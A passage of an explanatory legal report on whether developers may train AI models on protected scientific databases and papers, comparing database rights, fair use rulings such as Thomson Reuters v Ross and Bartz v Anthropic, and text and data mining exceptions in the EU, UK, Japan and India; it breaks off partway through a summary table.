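Grants cause a second problem, because an institute that spends only public money may not have risked anything. National courts have sometimes refused the database right to publicly funded bodies for this reason. However, the University of Freiburg spent €34,900 compiling a list of the most important German poems, and the Court of Justice treated the result as a protected database in 2008, although nobody had asked it to rule on that point.

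Ownership is even harder to determine in large collaborations. If several institutions invest together, CLARIN advises assuming that they hold the right jointly and share the benefits in proportion to their investments, unless their contract says otherwise. Experts warned the Commission that big organisations could become joint owners without realising it. It is also unclear what happens when one partner is outside the EU. An AI developer seeking a licence might then struggle to find out whose permission it needed.

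A repository that only stores other people's files has little claim to any single dataset. If it pays to check and organise what it receives, it may hold a database right in the collection as a whole. Publishers often hold the copyright in the text and figures of the source papers. That copyright does not cover the measurements the papers report, but copying thousands of papers to extract the numbers also copies the protected text.

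### Does the right help or hinder science?

Some legal scholars argue that the database right makes it harder to rebuild old biological databases. Several long-running reference collections no longer meet researchers' needs. They may lack an interface for programs to fetch data, a record of changes between versions, or permanent identifiers for their entries. Another group could copy the contents into a modern system, but this means extracting the whole database, and a direct copy is the kind most likely to infringe.

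The right also arises automatically, without registration and even if the institute doesn't want it. An outsider usually can't tell whether it exists, because that depends on how much the institute invested and in what. These scholars think the uncertainty deters people from reusing even unprotected databases, particularly small organisations that can't afford lawyers. They would prefer to repeal the right, or at least to exclude publicly funded databases from it.

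This obstacle may be smaller in practice. An institute that has stopped maintaining a database would find it hard to show that a copy threatens its investment, as the 2021 ruling requires, and the right ends anyway 15 years after the last substantial update. A rebuilt version that adds new data or functions is safer than a replica. The EU's 2019 Open Data Directive also restricts public bodies from using the right to block reuse, although it has exceptions and its effect on research data is not fully clear. The host's case is strongest when a database is out of date but still running, because the host has something to lose and may not want to be replaced.

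Repeal would also have drawbacks. Companies would lose rights they have paid to build up, and some might see this as a breach of their property rights. Repeal might not open the data either, since the owner of an unprotected database can still restrict its users by contract.

The European Commission evaluated the EU's database right in 2005 and 2018, and both times found no proven effect on database production. Europe's share of the entries in a large commercial directory of databases fell from 33% to 24% between 2002 and 2004, while the share of the United States, which has no such right, rose from 62% to 72%. The gap was fairly stable after that. The directory mainly covers databases that companies sell, so these figures are weak evidence about scientific ones. In a survey for the 2018 evaluation, most database owners reported that the directive behind the right had not influenced their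 decisions to invest.

The Commission also found no sign that the right was restricting access to significant amounts of data. Academics were still unhappy with it. Three quarters of respondents to the public consultation thought it failed to balance the interests of owners and users, but only nine respondents said they worked in research or education.

Owners valued the right mainly because they could use it against third parties with whom they had no contract. But they told the Commission that copying is expensive to prove once somebody has reformatted the data or merged them with other data. Developers of enzyme models routinely do both before training.

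## Does training on protected data break copyright law in the United States?

Training on bare measurements does not infringe copyright, because US copyright does not cover facts. Training on the protected parts of a dataset, such as a curator's written comments, can infringe, especially if the model competes with the dataset. In September 2026 the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training decided against a company that had used a rival's editorial notes to train a search tool. A year earlier, two trial judges in California had ruled that chatbot developers could train on books, although one of them expected most such training to be unlawful.

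### Fair use

A developer usually copies a work several times in order to train on it, for example by downloading it and converting it into a training file. Each copy infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed or the developer has a defence. The main defence in the United States is fair use, and judges weigh four factors to decide whether it applies:

- **Purpose of the use.** Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original.
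- **Nature of the work.** A factual work gets less protection than a novel.
- **Amount taken.** Copying a whole work counts against the user, but judges may accept it if the purpose requires it.
- **Effect on the market.** Judges ask whether the use harms the sales or value of the original, for instance by replacing it.

The first and last factors usually matter most. Google scanned more than 20 million books without permission so that people could search them and see short extracts. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2015 that this was fair, because the search tool gave readers information about the books without replacing them. In 1994 the same court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* to keep in their files. Publishers already sold licences for that kind of copying, so Texaco had deprived them of income.

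### How Ross trained on Westlaw's notes

The September 2026 case concerns legal research, but the material resembles a curated scientific database. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of US court decisions. Nobody owns the decisions, just as nobody owns a measurement. Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in each decision. They link each headnote to the passage it comes from and sort the headnotes by topic under the Key Number System. The editors' guidelines are to follow the court's language in general but to make each headnote clear to someone who has not read the decision.

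Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a tool that let lawyers ask a question in plain language and get back the most relevant passages from about ten million court decisions. To train it, Ross needed many questions matched with good and bad answers. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, according to *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, an account of the case by the law firm Stevens & Lee, so Ross hired a company called LegalEase Solutions to write the examples.

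LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. For those questions, the passage they labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into a training file, and the tool learned which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question.

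Ross therefore used the editors' wording in its questions and, less directly, their judgement about which passage supported which point. That judgement is close to what a developer takes from the enzyme database, where curators have decided which value belongs to which enzyme, but the courts' findings of copying concerned the wording.

The finished tool generated no text of its own and never showed users a headnote. But Ross advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, and Ross has since gone out of business.

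### Why Ross lost

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge acting as the trial judge, decided in 2023 that a jury should hear the case. Two days before the trial, he postponed it and invited new arguments. Bibas (2025) then reversed most of his 2023 decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters on the main questions.

He started with 2,830 headnotes that Ross's expert had picked out because the matching questions closely resembled them. For 2,243 of these, he found the question so close to the headnote, and so far from the wording of the court decision, that no reasonable jury could doubt the copying. He considered the headnotes original even where they stayed close to the decision, because the editor had chosen which point to extract, much as a sculptor chooses what to cut from a block of marble.

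Two of the fair use factors favoured Ross, because the headnotes were not very creative and Ross's customers never saw them. Bibas gave more weight to the other two, which favoured Thomson Reuters. Ross had used the headnotes commercially, for much the same purpose as Westlaw, and had set out to replace it. Bibas also thought that the copying could harm a potential market for headnotes as training data.

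Ross had pointed to earlier cases in which software companies copied a rival's program to learn how it worked. Judges had allowed this because the companies could not reach the unprotected parts of the program without copying all of it. Bibas replied that Ross did not need the headnotes in the same way, because its contractor could have written questions from the court decisions themselves.

Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found it puzzling that Bibas did not consider the use transformative, even though he had accepted that the tool's output contained only court decisions and no headnotes. Bibas focused on purpose, and both products served lawyers searching for case law, although a database of notes for human readers and a program that learns to rank passages do look like different things.

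The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes had the small amount of creativity that the law requires, and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose to compete directly. By then Ross no longer disputed that its contractors had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for their copying.

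Ross also never argued in its appeal that the Key Number System was unoriginal, so the Third Circuit did not rule on that question. Whether such systems are original enough for copyright therefore remains open for science, where many datasets depend on classification schemes that somebody had to devise.

### The argument about merger

When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, US courts refuse to protect any of them, because copyright in the expression would in effect give its owner the idea as well. Lawyers call this rule merger, because the idea and its expression have merged. The Third Circuit refused to apply it in a dispute over a full-body banana costume, because rivals could still make other costumes that looked like bananas (listed in Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*).

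Bibas applied similar reasoning to the headnotes, writing that there are many ways to express a point of law. Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) calls this a misunderstanding. The group, a non-profit for authors who want their work to reach a wide public, argues that the headnotes mostly quote court decisions or paraphrase them in a basic way. A sentence can nearly always be reworded, so merger would hardly ever apply if having another possible wording were enough to rule it out. The group supported Ross in the appeal and repeated its criticism in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

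The evidence somewhat favours Bibas. The 2,243 headnotes were the ones whose wording clearly differed from that of the decisions, so the editors had evidently found another way to make each point. But the Authors Alliance is right that the test could go too far. Even the curator's short comment about a unit error could be reworded, so it might escape merger under this test, though it is probably too routine to be original. A longer comment evaluating conflicting measurements now has a good claim to protection in the Third Circuit.

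### The building standards case

While Ross's appeal was pending, the Third Circuit also ruled in a dispute between ASTM, which writes technical standards, and UpCodes, which publishes building codes online. Cities and states often make ASTM's standards binding by referring to them in their codes, and UpCodes posted the standards along with the codes. In 2024 a trial judge refused to order UpCodes to stop because he thought its use was probably fair, since it told people what the law required.

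The Third Circuit issued its opinion in the UpCodes case on 7 April 2026. Later that month, the court gave both sides in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) two weeks to explain how that opinion affected Ross's appeal.

UpCodes copied much more visibly than Ross, since anyone could read the standards on its website. The trial judge tolerated this because the standards had become part of the law. Westlaw's headnotes are a private company's guide to the law, and lawyers can read the decisions without them. Most scientific datasets, like the headnotes, are not part of the law. A table of exposure limits or a test method that a regulator has written into its rules would be closer to the ASTM standards, so a developer would have a better argument for copying it.

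### How far the Ross ruling reaches

The ruling is not yet final. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the three-judge panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. There was no sign of a decision by early December 2026. Ross has also said it intends to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court* (2026).

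The decision binds trial judges only in the Third Circuit, and most lawsuits against chatbot developers are elsewhere. The judges also stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI. *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nevertheless expect the reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases soon. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues the point in its title on behalf of an association of copyright owners.

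Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the Third Circuit's decision as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market for training data exists or is emerging. The court's holding is narrower and rests on the use of original notes by a direct competitor.

The limit to non-generative AI does little to protect makers of specialist models. A model that predicts enzyme speeds is also non-generative, and its training examples, which pair an input with a correct answer, look a lot like Ross's memos.

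### The rulings on books

The two California cases concerned general-purpose models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup considered the training separately from how Anthropic acquired the books. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and found it to be fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. They did complain that it would help people write competing ones, which Alsup compared to objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write. He found that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic destroyed each printed copy and kept only the digital one. Building a permanent library of pirated books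 was not fair use, even though the company had trained on some of them.

Anthropic then faced a trial over pirated copies of roughly 480,000 books. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work if the copying was wilful, so the company could in theory have owed up to $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, so the payment was for the piracy, although Mills, who dates the final approval to July 2026, describes the settlement as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling on training.

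Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's ruling. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative, but he thought Alsup had paid too little attention to the market, because a model that can produce endless competing books might harm authors even if none of those books copies theirs. Chhabria expected this theory, known as market dilution, to defeat fair use in many cases.

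Meta won because the authors had barely raised this theory and had no real evidence for it. They argued instead that Llama could reproduce their books, but it would not produce more than 50 words of any of them. They also claimed lost fees for training licences. Chhabria refused to count these because the authors were entitled to them only if training without a licence was unlawful, which was the question he had to decide. He and Alsup disagree on this point with Bibas, who did count harm to a potential market for training data.

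Chhabria treated the pirated sources as relevant but not decisive. His ruling covers only the thirteen authors and left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

### Bare measurements and the papers they come from

A developer who takes only the 50,000 values from the enzyme database needs no fair use defence, even if it is a direct competitor, as Feist was. Ross's plan to replace Westlaw counted against fair use only because Ross had copied protected notes. If LegalEase had written its own questions and chosen its own passages, Ross could have competed with Westlaw without infringing copyright.

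The outcome would have been less clear if LegalEase had written its own questions but still used Westlaw's links to find the best passages, because the courts did not have to decide whether those links are protected on their own. A developer who copied a whole hand-picked set of enzyme values might still need to rely on fair use, because the selection has thin copyright.

Collecting the values from the original papers means copying protected text, as Wei and colleagues did when they ran their fine-tuned model over published papers. Developers can rely on the software cases that Ross could not use, because extracting a number from a paper requires copying at least part of it, and the result is a table of facts that copyright does not protect. The Google ruling helps them too. Publishers can answer with the Texaco ruling, which also involved company scientists and journal articles. But Texaco's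 copies were for people to read and replaced extra subscriptions. A table of reaction speeds replaces very little of the paper, so the developers probably have the better argument if they got the papers lawfully.

Pirate libraries hold millions of scientific papers as well as books. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could be liable for building a collection from them, even if training on the same papers would have been fair use. The source of the files also matters in newer cases. Canadian news publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2026 added claims for getting around technical protections, according to Mills.

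### Comments, research models and substitutes

The Ross decision affects a dataset's written parts most. Light rewording gives little legal protection, since LegalEase had turned the headnotes into questions and Bibas still found copying. A developer can safely use a comment's conclusion, for instance by marking a value as corrected, as long as the training file doesn't copy the curator's sentences. This matters mainly for developers who collect web pages in bulk, since builders of specialist models usually drop the comments.

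Suppose a university group trains a model on the database's values and comments to predict which mutations would make an enzyme faster. It publishes the model for free, and the model never repeats a comment. Nobody would use the model to look up a measurement, so both the purpose and the market effect favour the group. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a draft report in May 2025, which considered non-commercial research that doesn't reproduce the works in its output likely to be fair, and commercial training that produces competing content much less likely to be. A company that later adapts the group's training file for its own product would have to defend its own use, because fair use depends on who is copying and why.

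If a company fine-tuned a chatbot on every comment in the database and sold it as a quicker way to find reliable enzyme values, it would be doing something close to what Ross did. It would be copying original notes for the same purpose as the database and seeking the same users. The database's host would have a good case in the Third Circuit. In California, judging by Chhabria's ruling, it would also need solid evidence of harm.

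That evidence could be hard to find. Westlaw lost paying law firms to Ross, but a free database has no sales to lose, which weakens its claim under the EU database right too. The host would also have to show that the harm came from copying the comments. If users left because the chatbot could give them the numbers, the host would have no copyright claim for that loss.

Winning a lawsuit might not bring in much money either. Thomson Reuters had registered its copyright in Westlaw, but many research institutes do not register their databases in the United States. A German institute can sue there without registering, but it can claim statutory damages, the kind that pushed Anthropic to settle, only if it registered early enough. Otherwise it has to prove its own losses or the developer's profits from the copying. The Anthropic settlement covered only registered books, so scientists whose papers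 were in the same pirate libraries got nothing for them.

For fixed damages, US law also counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. Anthropic paid for each of about 480,000 books, but a developer who copied 10,000 comments from one enzyme database would probably owe a single award of at most $150,000.

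## What do the European Union and other jurisdictions allow?

In the European Union, a company may copy a protected database to train a model if it has lawful access to the data and the owner has not opted out. Universities may do so even if the owner has opted out. The United Kingdom is stricter with companies, Japan is more permissive, and a court in India has provisionally sided with a chatbot developer. The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on AI training.

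### The research exception and the general exception

The EU's rules concern text and data mining, which *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations. A program that works out how an enzyme's sequence relates to its speed fits this definition well.

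The research exception in Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy protected material to mine it for scientific research. The general exception in Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, do this for any purpose, unless the owner opts out by expressly reserving the right to mine. Owners cannot opt out of the research exception.

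Contracts cannot remove the research exception either, because the directive makes such terms unenforceable, but it has no equivalent rule for the general exception. If a university and a company have both accepted terms of use that prohibit mining the enzyme database, the university may mine it anyway but the company may not. White and Bogataj Jančič treat this as one of the main differences between the exceptions in *Articles 3-4*, a guide representing the views of research libraries and the campaign group Communia.

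Both exceptions apply to the database right as well as to copyright. A developer who relies on one of them can therefore download all 50,000 enzyme entries, which would otherwise count as extracting a substantial part of the database. But the exceptions cover only copying and extraction. Posting the training file online makes its contents available to the public, which requires the owner's permission. OpenFold can publish its training data because the Protein Data Bank's files are free for any use. A group that trained on a protected enzyme database could publish its model but probably not the entries it had copied.

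Neither mining exception entitles a dataset's makers to payment or credit. The directive's preamble advises member states against compensating rightholders and describes the harm from research mining as minimal. By contrast, teachers who use the directive's teaching exception must name the source where possible.

The exceptions also have different rules for keeping copies. A university can store its copies securely and keep them to verify its results, while a company can keep them only for as long as the mining requires. The limit on companies protects owners against a permanent private library of their work, but it can also give a company a legal reason to delete the file that would show what it trained on.

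### What lawful access requires

Both exceptions require lawful access, which includes subscriptions, open access licences and material freely available online. Anyone who can open the enzyme database on a public website therefore has lawful access to it, even if the host never thought about AI.

If a host gives academics free accounts but charges companies, a company that hasn't paid lacks lawful access and cannot rely on the general exception, even if it borrows a university employee's password. A university with an account can mine everything the account opens. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that the lawful access requirement does not let a publisher sell a university access for reading and prohibit mining in the same contract.

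Hosts can still protect their servers under the research exception. They may check users' network addresses or make them log in, as long as these measures go no further than the security of the system requires. A host that struggles with automated traffic, like the Centre for Humanitarian Data, could limit how fast a university's program downloads files, but it could not use security as an excuse to keep researchers out.

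The exceptions may not matter much for a free database, because its host may be unable to show the harm that the database right requires. They matter more for databases that charge companies, and for the published papers behind the data, because copyright in the papers requires no proof of harm.

### Kneschke v LAION

German courts have applied both exceptions to an AI dataset. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, published a free dataset of about 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a text description. Stability AI used parts of it to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. To build the dataset, LAION downloaded the images and had a program check whether each description matched its image. One of the images was a photograph by Robert Kneschke, who sued LAION. LAION had taken the photograph from the website of a photo agency whose terms prohibited the use of automated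 programs.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed his claim in September 2024, and the city's Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025. The case concerned only the copy that LAION made to compare the picture with its description, so neither court had to decide whether training a model on the picture would have been lawful.

Both courts let LAION use the research exception although it was not a university. The 2024 judgment, translated in Pesch's *The case of LAION* (2025), held that making a dataset to give it away is non-commercial even if companies later use it commercially. The appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, treated building the dataset as research in itself because it was a methodical step towards later knowledge, according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht*.

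Under this reasoning, scientific curators such as the institute behind the enzyme database could run a language model over thousands of papers and extract the measurements, whatever the publishers' terms. Another non-profit group could then copy the institute's database on the same grounds.

The appeal court also found that the general exception applied, because the agency's opt-out was not in the right form. The directive requires owners to reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner", such as machine-readable means for material online. The agency had written its ban in ordinary language, which the 2024 judgment had suggested might be enough, since AI can read it. The appeal court held that the ban was not machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture in 2021. As heise online's *AI Training* notes, a better-worded opt-out would not have stopped LAION, because the research exception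 allows no opt-outs.

A "no AI training" notice that a database host put on its terms page in 2021 may therefore have had no legal effect. The same notice might work today, because programs are much better at interpreting text. The directive's preamble also lists a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means, which supports a broader interpretation than the Hamburg court's.

The appeal court accepted that Kneschke could benefit from an opt-out by his agency, because he had used the agency to market his pictures. By analogy, a repository's opt-out might count for scientists who deposit files there, at least if they own any rights to reserve.

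Lawyers disagree about how much weight the opt-out ruling carries. The court's press release presents it as a ground for the decision, while Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) treats it as a side remark. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle the matter, as the case is pending there according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*.

### When a university gathers the data and a company trains the model

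The directive defines a research organisation as a body whose main goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. It must also either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission recognised by the state. A company with decisive influence over it must not get preferential access to its results. Google DeepMind publishes in scientific journals but would not qualify, because it belongs to Alphabet, whose drug discovery company got privileged access to AlphaFold 3.

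Kneschke argued that LAION failed this test because Stability AI had supported its work. The Regional Court found insufficient evidence that Stability AI controlled LAION or had privileged access to its results.

The directive encourages partnerships between universities and companies, and lets a university use a company's technology for mining. Suppose a university and a company run a joint project in which the university downloads the enzyme database and the company trains a model on its own computers. If the university directs the research and publishes the results, the research exception probably covers the training too.

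However, if the university gives its file to the company to train a commercial product, the company makes its own copies for its own purposes and needs the general exception. If the institute has opted out, the company infringes even though the university downloaded the data lawfully. German law lets non-commercial researchers share copies with a closed group for joint research, but they must stop sharing when the project ends.

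LAION avoided part of this problem by publishing links, so every company that used its dataset had to download the pictures itself. That would not work for the enzyme values, because links would send each company back to the institute's website and its opt-out. A university that instead published a spreadsheet of all 50,000 values would be publishing the database's contents.

The definition of a research organisation also has a gap, because it rules out preferential access only for companies with decisive influence over the organisation. On a literal reading, a university would keep its status if a sponsor without such influence paid for one project and got the model a year before everyone else.

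Critics call it "data laundering" when a non-profit collects material under generous research rules and companies profit from it. How far the rules allow this depends on what counts as scientific research. The directive says only that the term covers both the natural and the human sciences. *Mission without definition no more*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, points out that EU law has given research special treatment for more than 30 years with little formal definition. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition for data protection law under which research may also serve a commercial interest, but that definition would not automatically apply to copyright law.

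A narrow definition that excluded building datasets would be hard to defend, because compiling and checking data is a large part of scientific work. The critics are really concerned about what companies do with the results. Courts can deal with that by requiring each company to justify its own copies, as the directive already seems to do. But the institute would first have to find out that the company had used its data, which would be difficult in practice.

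### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice is considering its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the company relies on a special right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online uses of their articles, and told the Court that it was not claiming copyright. Its main example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked to summarise it, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and local objections to the plan, neither of which was in the article.

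A court in Budapest sent the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, urged caution because the facts of the case were unclear. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges often follow such opinions but are not bound by them. They are now deliberating and have not set a date for the judgment.

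Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because he did not regard training as an "online use", the only kind of use that the press right covers. He discussed training anyway for completeness, but warned in the introduction to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

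In his view, training involves acts of reproduction, so it needs either permission or an exception, and as a rule the general mining exception allows it. Under EU law, every copyright exception must cover only special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. He concluded that these conditions do not require a narrower reading of the mining exception.

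The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, supports his conclusion. It requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect opt-outs under this same exception, as the law firm Hannes Snellman explains, and that duty would make little sense if the exception did not cover training. The argument against his conclusion is that lawmakers wrote the exception with analysis in mind, before chatbots were common, and that copying most of the internet is hardly a special case. The exception fits a specialist enzyme model more easily, because the model's whole purpose is to find correlations in data.

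*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the limits that Szpunar would set. Developers could not train on obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection. They would also have to respect opt-outs, including those in a site's robots.txt file, which contains instructions for crawlers. A statement in the terms of use might also count as an opt-out if current crawlers can interpret it reliably. This is more favourable to owners than the Hamburg appeal ruling, although that ruling concerned the technology of 2021.

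Most of the opinion deals with retrieval. Szpunar thinks a chatbot is free to repeat the facts in an article, but may infringe the press right if it gets past a paywall or follows the wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. The press right would not help scientists, because the directive excludes scientific journals from it. The host of a scientific database has to rely on copyright or the database right, and an answer that quotes one enzyme value takes far too little to infringe the database right.

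In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, the Krakow economist Bartłomiej Biga (2026) argues for a relaxed approach to training because owners keep their rights against infringing answers even if training is unrestricted. This protection works for novels and photographs but offers little to the makers of scientific data. A predicted reaction speed isn't a copy of anything, and owners of measurements can lose most of their influence once training is over. Biga also concedes that opt-outs need clear, standard formats to work.

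### When the model memorises its training data

The general exception may not cover everything a model retains from training. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce when given simple prompts.

The court held that the model contained copies of the lyrics, even though they existed only as probabilities spread over its weights. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the model gave the successive words of the lyrics very high probabilities, often close to 100%. The judges accepted that mining can involve temporary copies for analysis, but found that a lasting copy in the finished model serves no further analysis. They distinguished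 the case from LAION's, which concerned an earlier stage.

Applied to the enzyme database, this reasoning would cover a curator's original paragraph if a chatbot could recite it, but not the value 14. A model that could recite thousands of entries might raise the harder question of whether its weights hold a substantial part of the database. The Munich case was not about the database right, and no court seems to have considered that question. A specialist model that predicts 15 where the database records 14 has not memorised the entry, so most enzyme models would face little legal risk.

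### Training outside the EU

These rules protect the German institute only if EU law applies to the training. Poesen (2025), in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, starts from the rule that the law of the country where the training takes place governs it. A company that copies the database and trains in Texas would therefore be subject to US law, which has no database right. The institute could argue that part of the extraction happened in Germany, where its server is, but a court might not agree.

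Recital 106 in the preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests that developers who offer a general-purpose model in the EU must respect EU copyright rules wherever they trained it. Lawmakers wanted to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training elsewhere. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, told MLex (*If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, 2025) that the recital creates more confusion than clarity, because copyright normally stops at the border. Recitals also help to interpret a law but don't create duties of their own.

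Even on the broadest reading, the AI Act's copyright duties apply only to general-purpose models. A company could train a specialist enzyme model in the United States, ignore the institute's opt-out and sell the model in Germany without breaching those duties.

At the Like Company hearing, Szpunar asked Google where it had trained Gemini. Guadamuz (2026) objected to that line of questioning in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*. Szpunar's opinion has a section on whether EU law can protect owners against training outside the EU, but this is in the part he considers hypothetical, so the Court may well leave the question open.

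### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before it had to adopt the 2019 directive and has no general exception for mining. Its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act lets people with lawful access copy a work for computational analysis only if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. As in the EU, contracts cannot remove this exception. Researchers must acknowledge the source unless this is impossible in practice. They may not pass their copies to anyone else without the owner's permission, so a British university would need that permission to give its training file to a company partner.

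The British exception covers copyright but not the UK's database right. To copy a substantial part of a protected database, a researcher has to rely on a separate rule, which permits fair dealing for non-commercial research if the researcher names the source. It is uncertain whether copying a whole database could be fair. Since 2021, the UK's database right has protected only databases from British makers and EU databases that already qualified. The German institute may therefore have no UK right in recent versions of its database.

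The main British case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also depended on where the training took place. Getty, a photo agency, sued over the use of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial in 2025, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It dropped its database right claim as a result.

Getty still argued that Stability was importing an unlawful copy by offering the model to British users. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the argument because the model's weights did not store the pictures. A week later the Munich court found copies of song lyrics in OpenAI's models. Differences between the cases partly explain the outcomes, since the Munich judges had evidence that the model could reproduce particular lyrics, while Getty did not claim that the weights contained its pictures. In December 2025 the High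 Court gave Getty permission to appeal. Unless the ruling is overturned, a company can train an enzyme model on British data abroad and sell it in Britain without infringing copyright there.

The UK government proposed an EU-style exception with an opt-out in December 2024. Musicians, writers and other creators objected strongly, and by the time the government published a report demanded by Parliament in March 2026, it no longer preferred that option. The law has not changed, so a company that trains on protected material in the UK needs a licence.

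### Japan

Japan's Copyright Act has allowed anyone to copy works for data analysis since 2019, including for commercial purposes. Article 30-4 covers uses whose purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in a work, such as training a program to learn statistical patterns from curators' comments. Rights holders cannot opt out.

The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. For example, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs says it would not cover a developer who copies a database for data analysis without paying, if the owner sells the database for that purpose. An institute that offered companies a paid, training-ready version of its database would therefore have a better legal position in Japan than one that only posted a notice against AI training.

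But that position depends on the institute having a copyright. Japan has no equivalent of the EU database right, and it protects a database only if its selection or structure is creative. In 2001 a Tokyo court held a company liable for copying a competitor's uncreative database of car data, but Japan's Supreme Court has since made such claims harder to win. Anyone who copies only the 50,000 values would probably need no copyright exception.

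### India

The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi for training ChatGPT on its articles. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop while the case continues. He found that storing ANI's works did not infringe its copyright, according to *OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement* (Prasad, 2026). He treated training as fair dealing, according to *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT* (Kishor, 2026). He also considered whether ChatGPT's answers infringe and whether an Indian court could hear the case.

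Bansal was also concerned that developing language models would become uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources, and that an order against ChatGPT would harm its millions of users. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, contrasts this view with a government white paper that favoured payment for rightholders.

ANI has appealed, and in September the High Court asked OpenAI to respond, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). ANI argues that the judge in effect applied American fair use. Indian law instead recognises fair dealing, which covers only listed purposes such as private research, criticism and news reporting. The objection is serious because building a commercial chatbot does not obviously fit any of the listed purposes. Srinivas and Vinu (2026),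 in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, describe the ruling as a narrow escape for OpenAI.

India has no database right either, and its Supreme Court requires some creativity for copyright in a compilation. The ruling therefore matters for the enzyme database's comments and the source papers, but the values are free to use regardless of the appeal's outcome.

### The enzyme database in each jurisdiction

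The table applies to a developer who downloads the whole database from the host's public website, trains in the country concerned and keeps the training file private. It also applies only to hosts that qualify for the local database right, if one exists.

| | University group, non-commercial model | Company, commercial model | Effect of an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Allowed, including the comments | Allowed, including the comments | Stops the company but not the university |
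| United Kingdom | Comments allowed; the full set of values uncertain | Needs a licence | None needed, since the company has to ask first |
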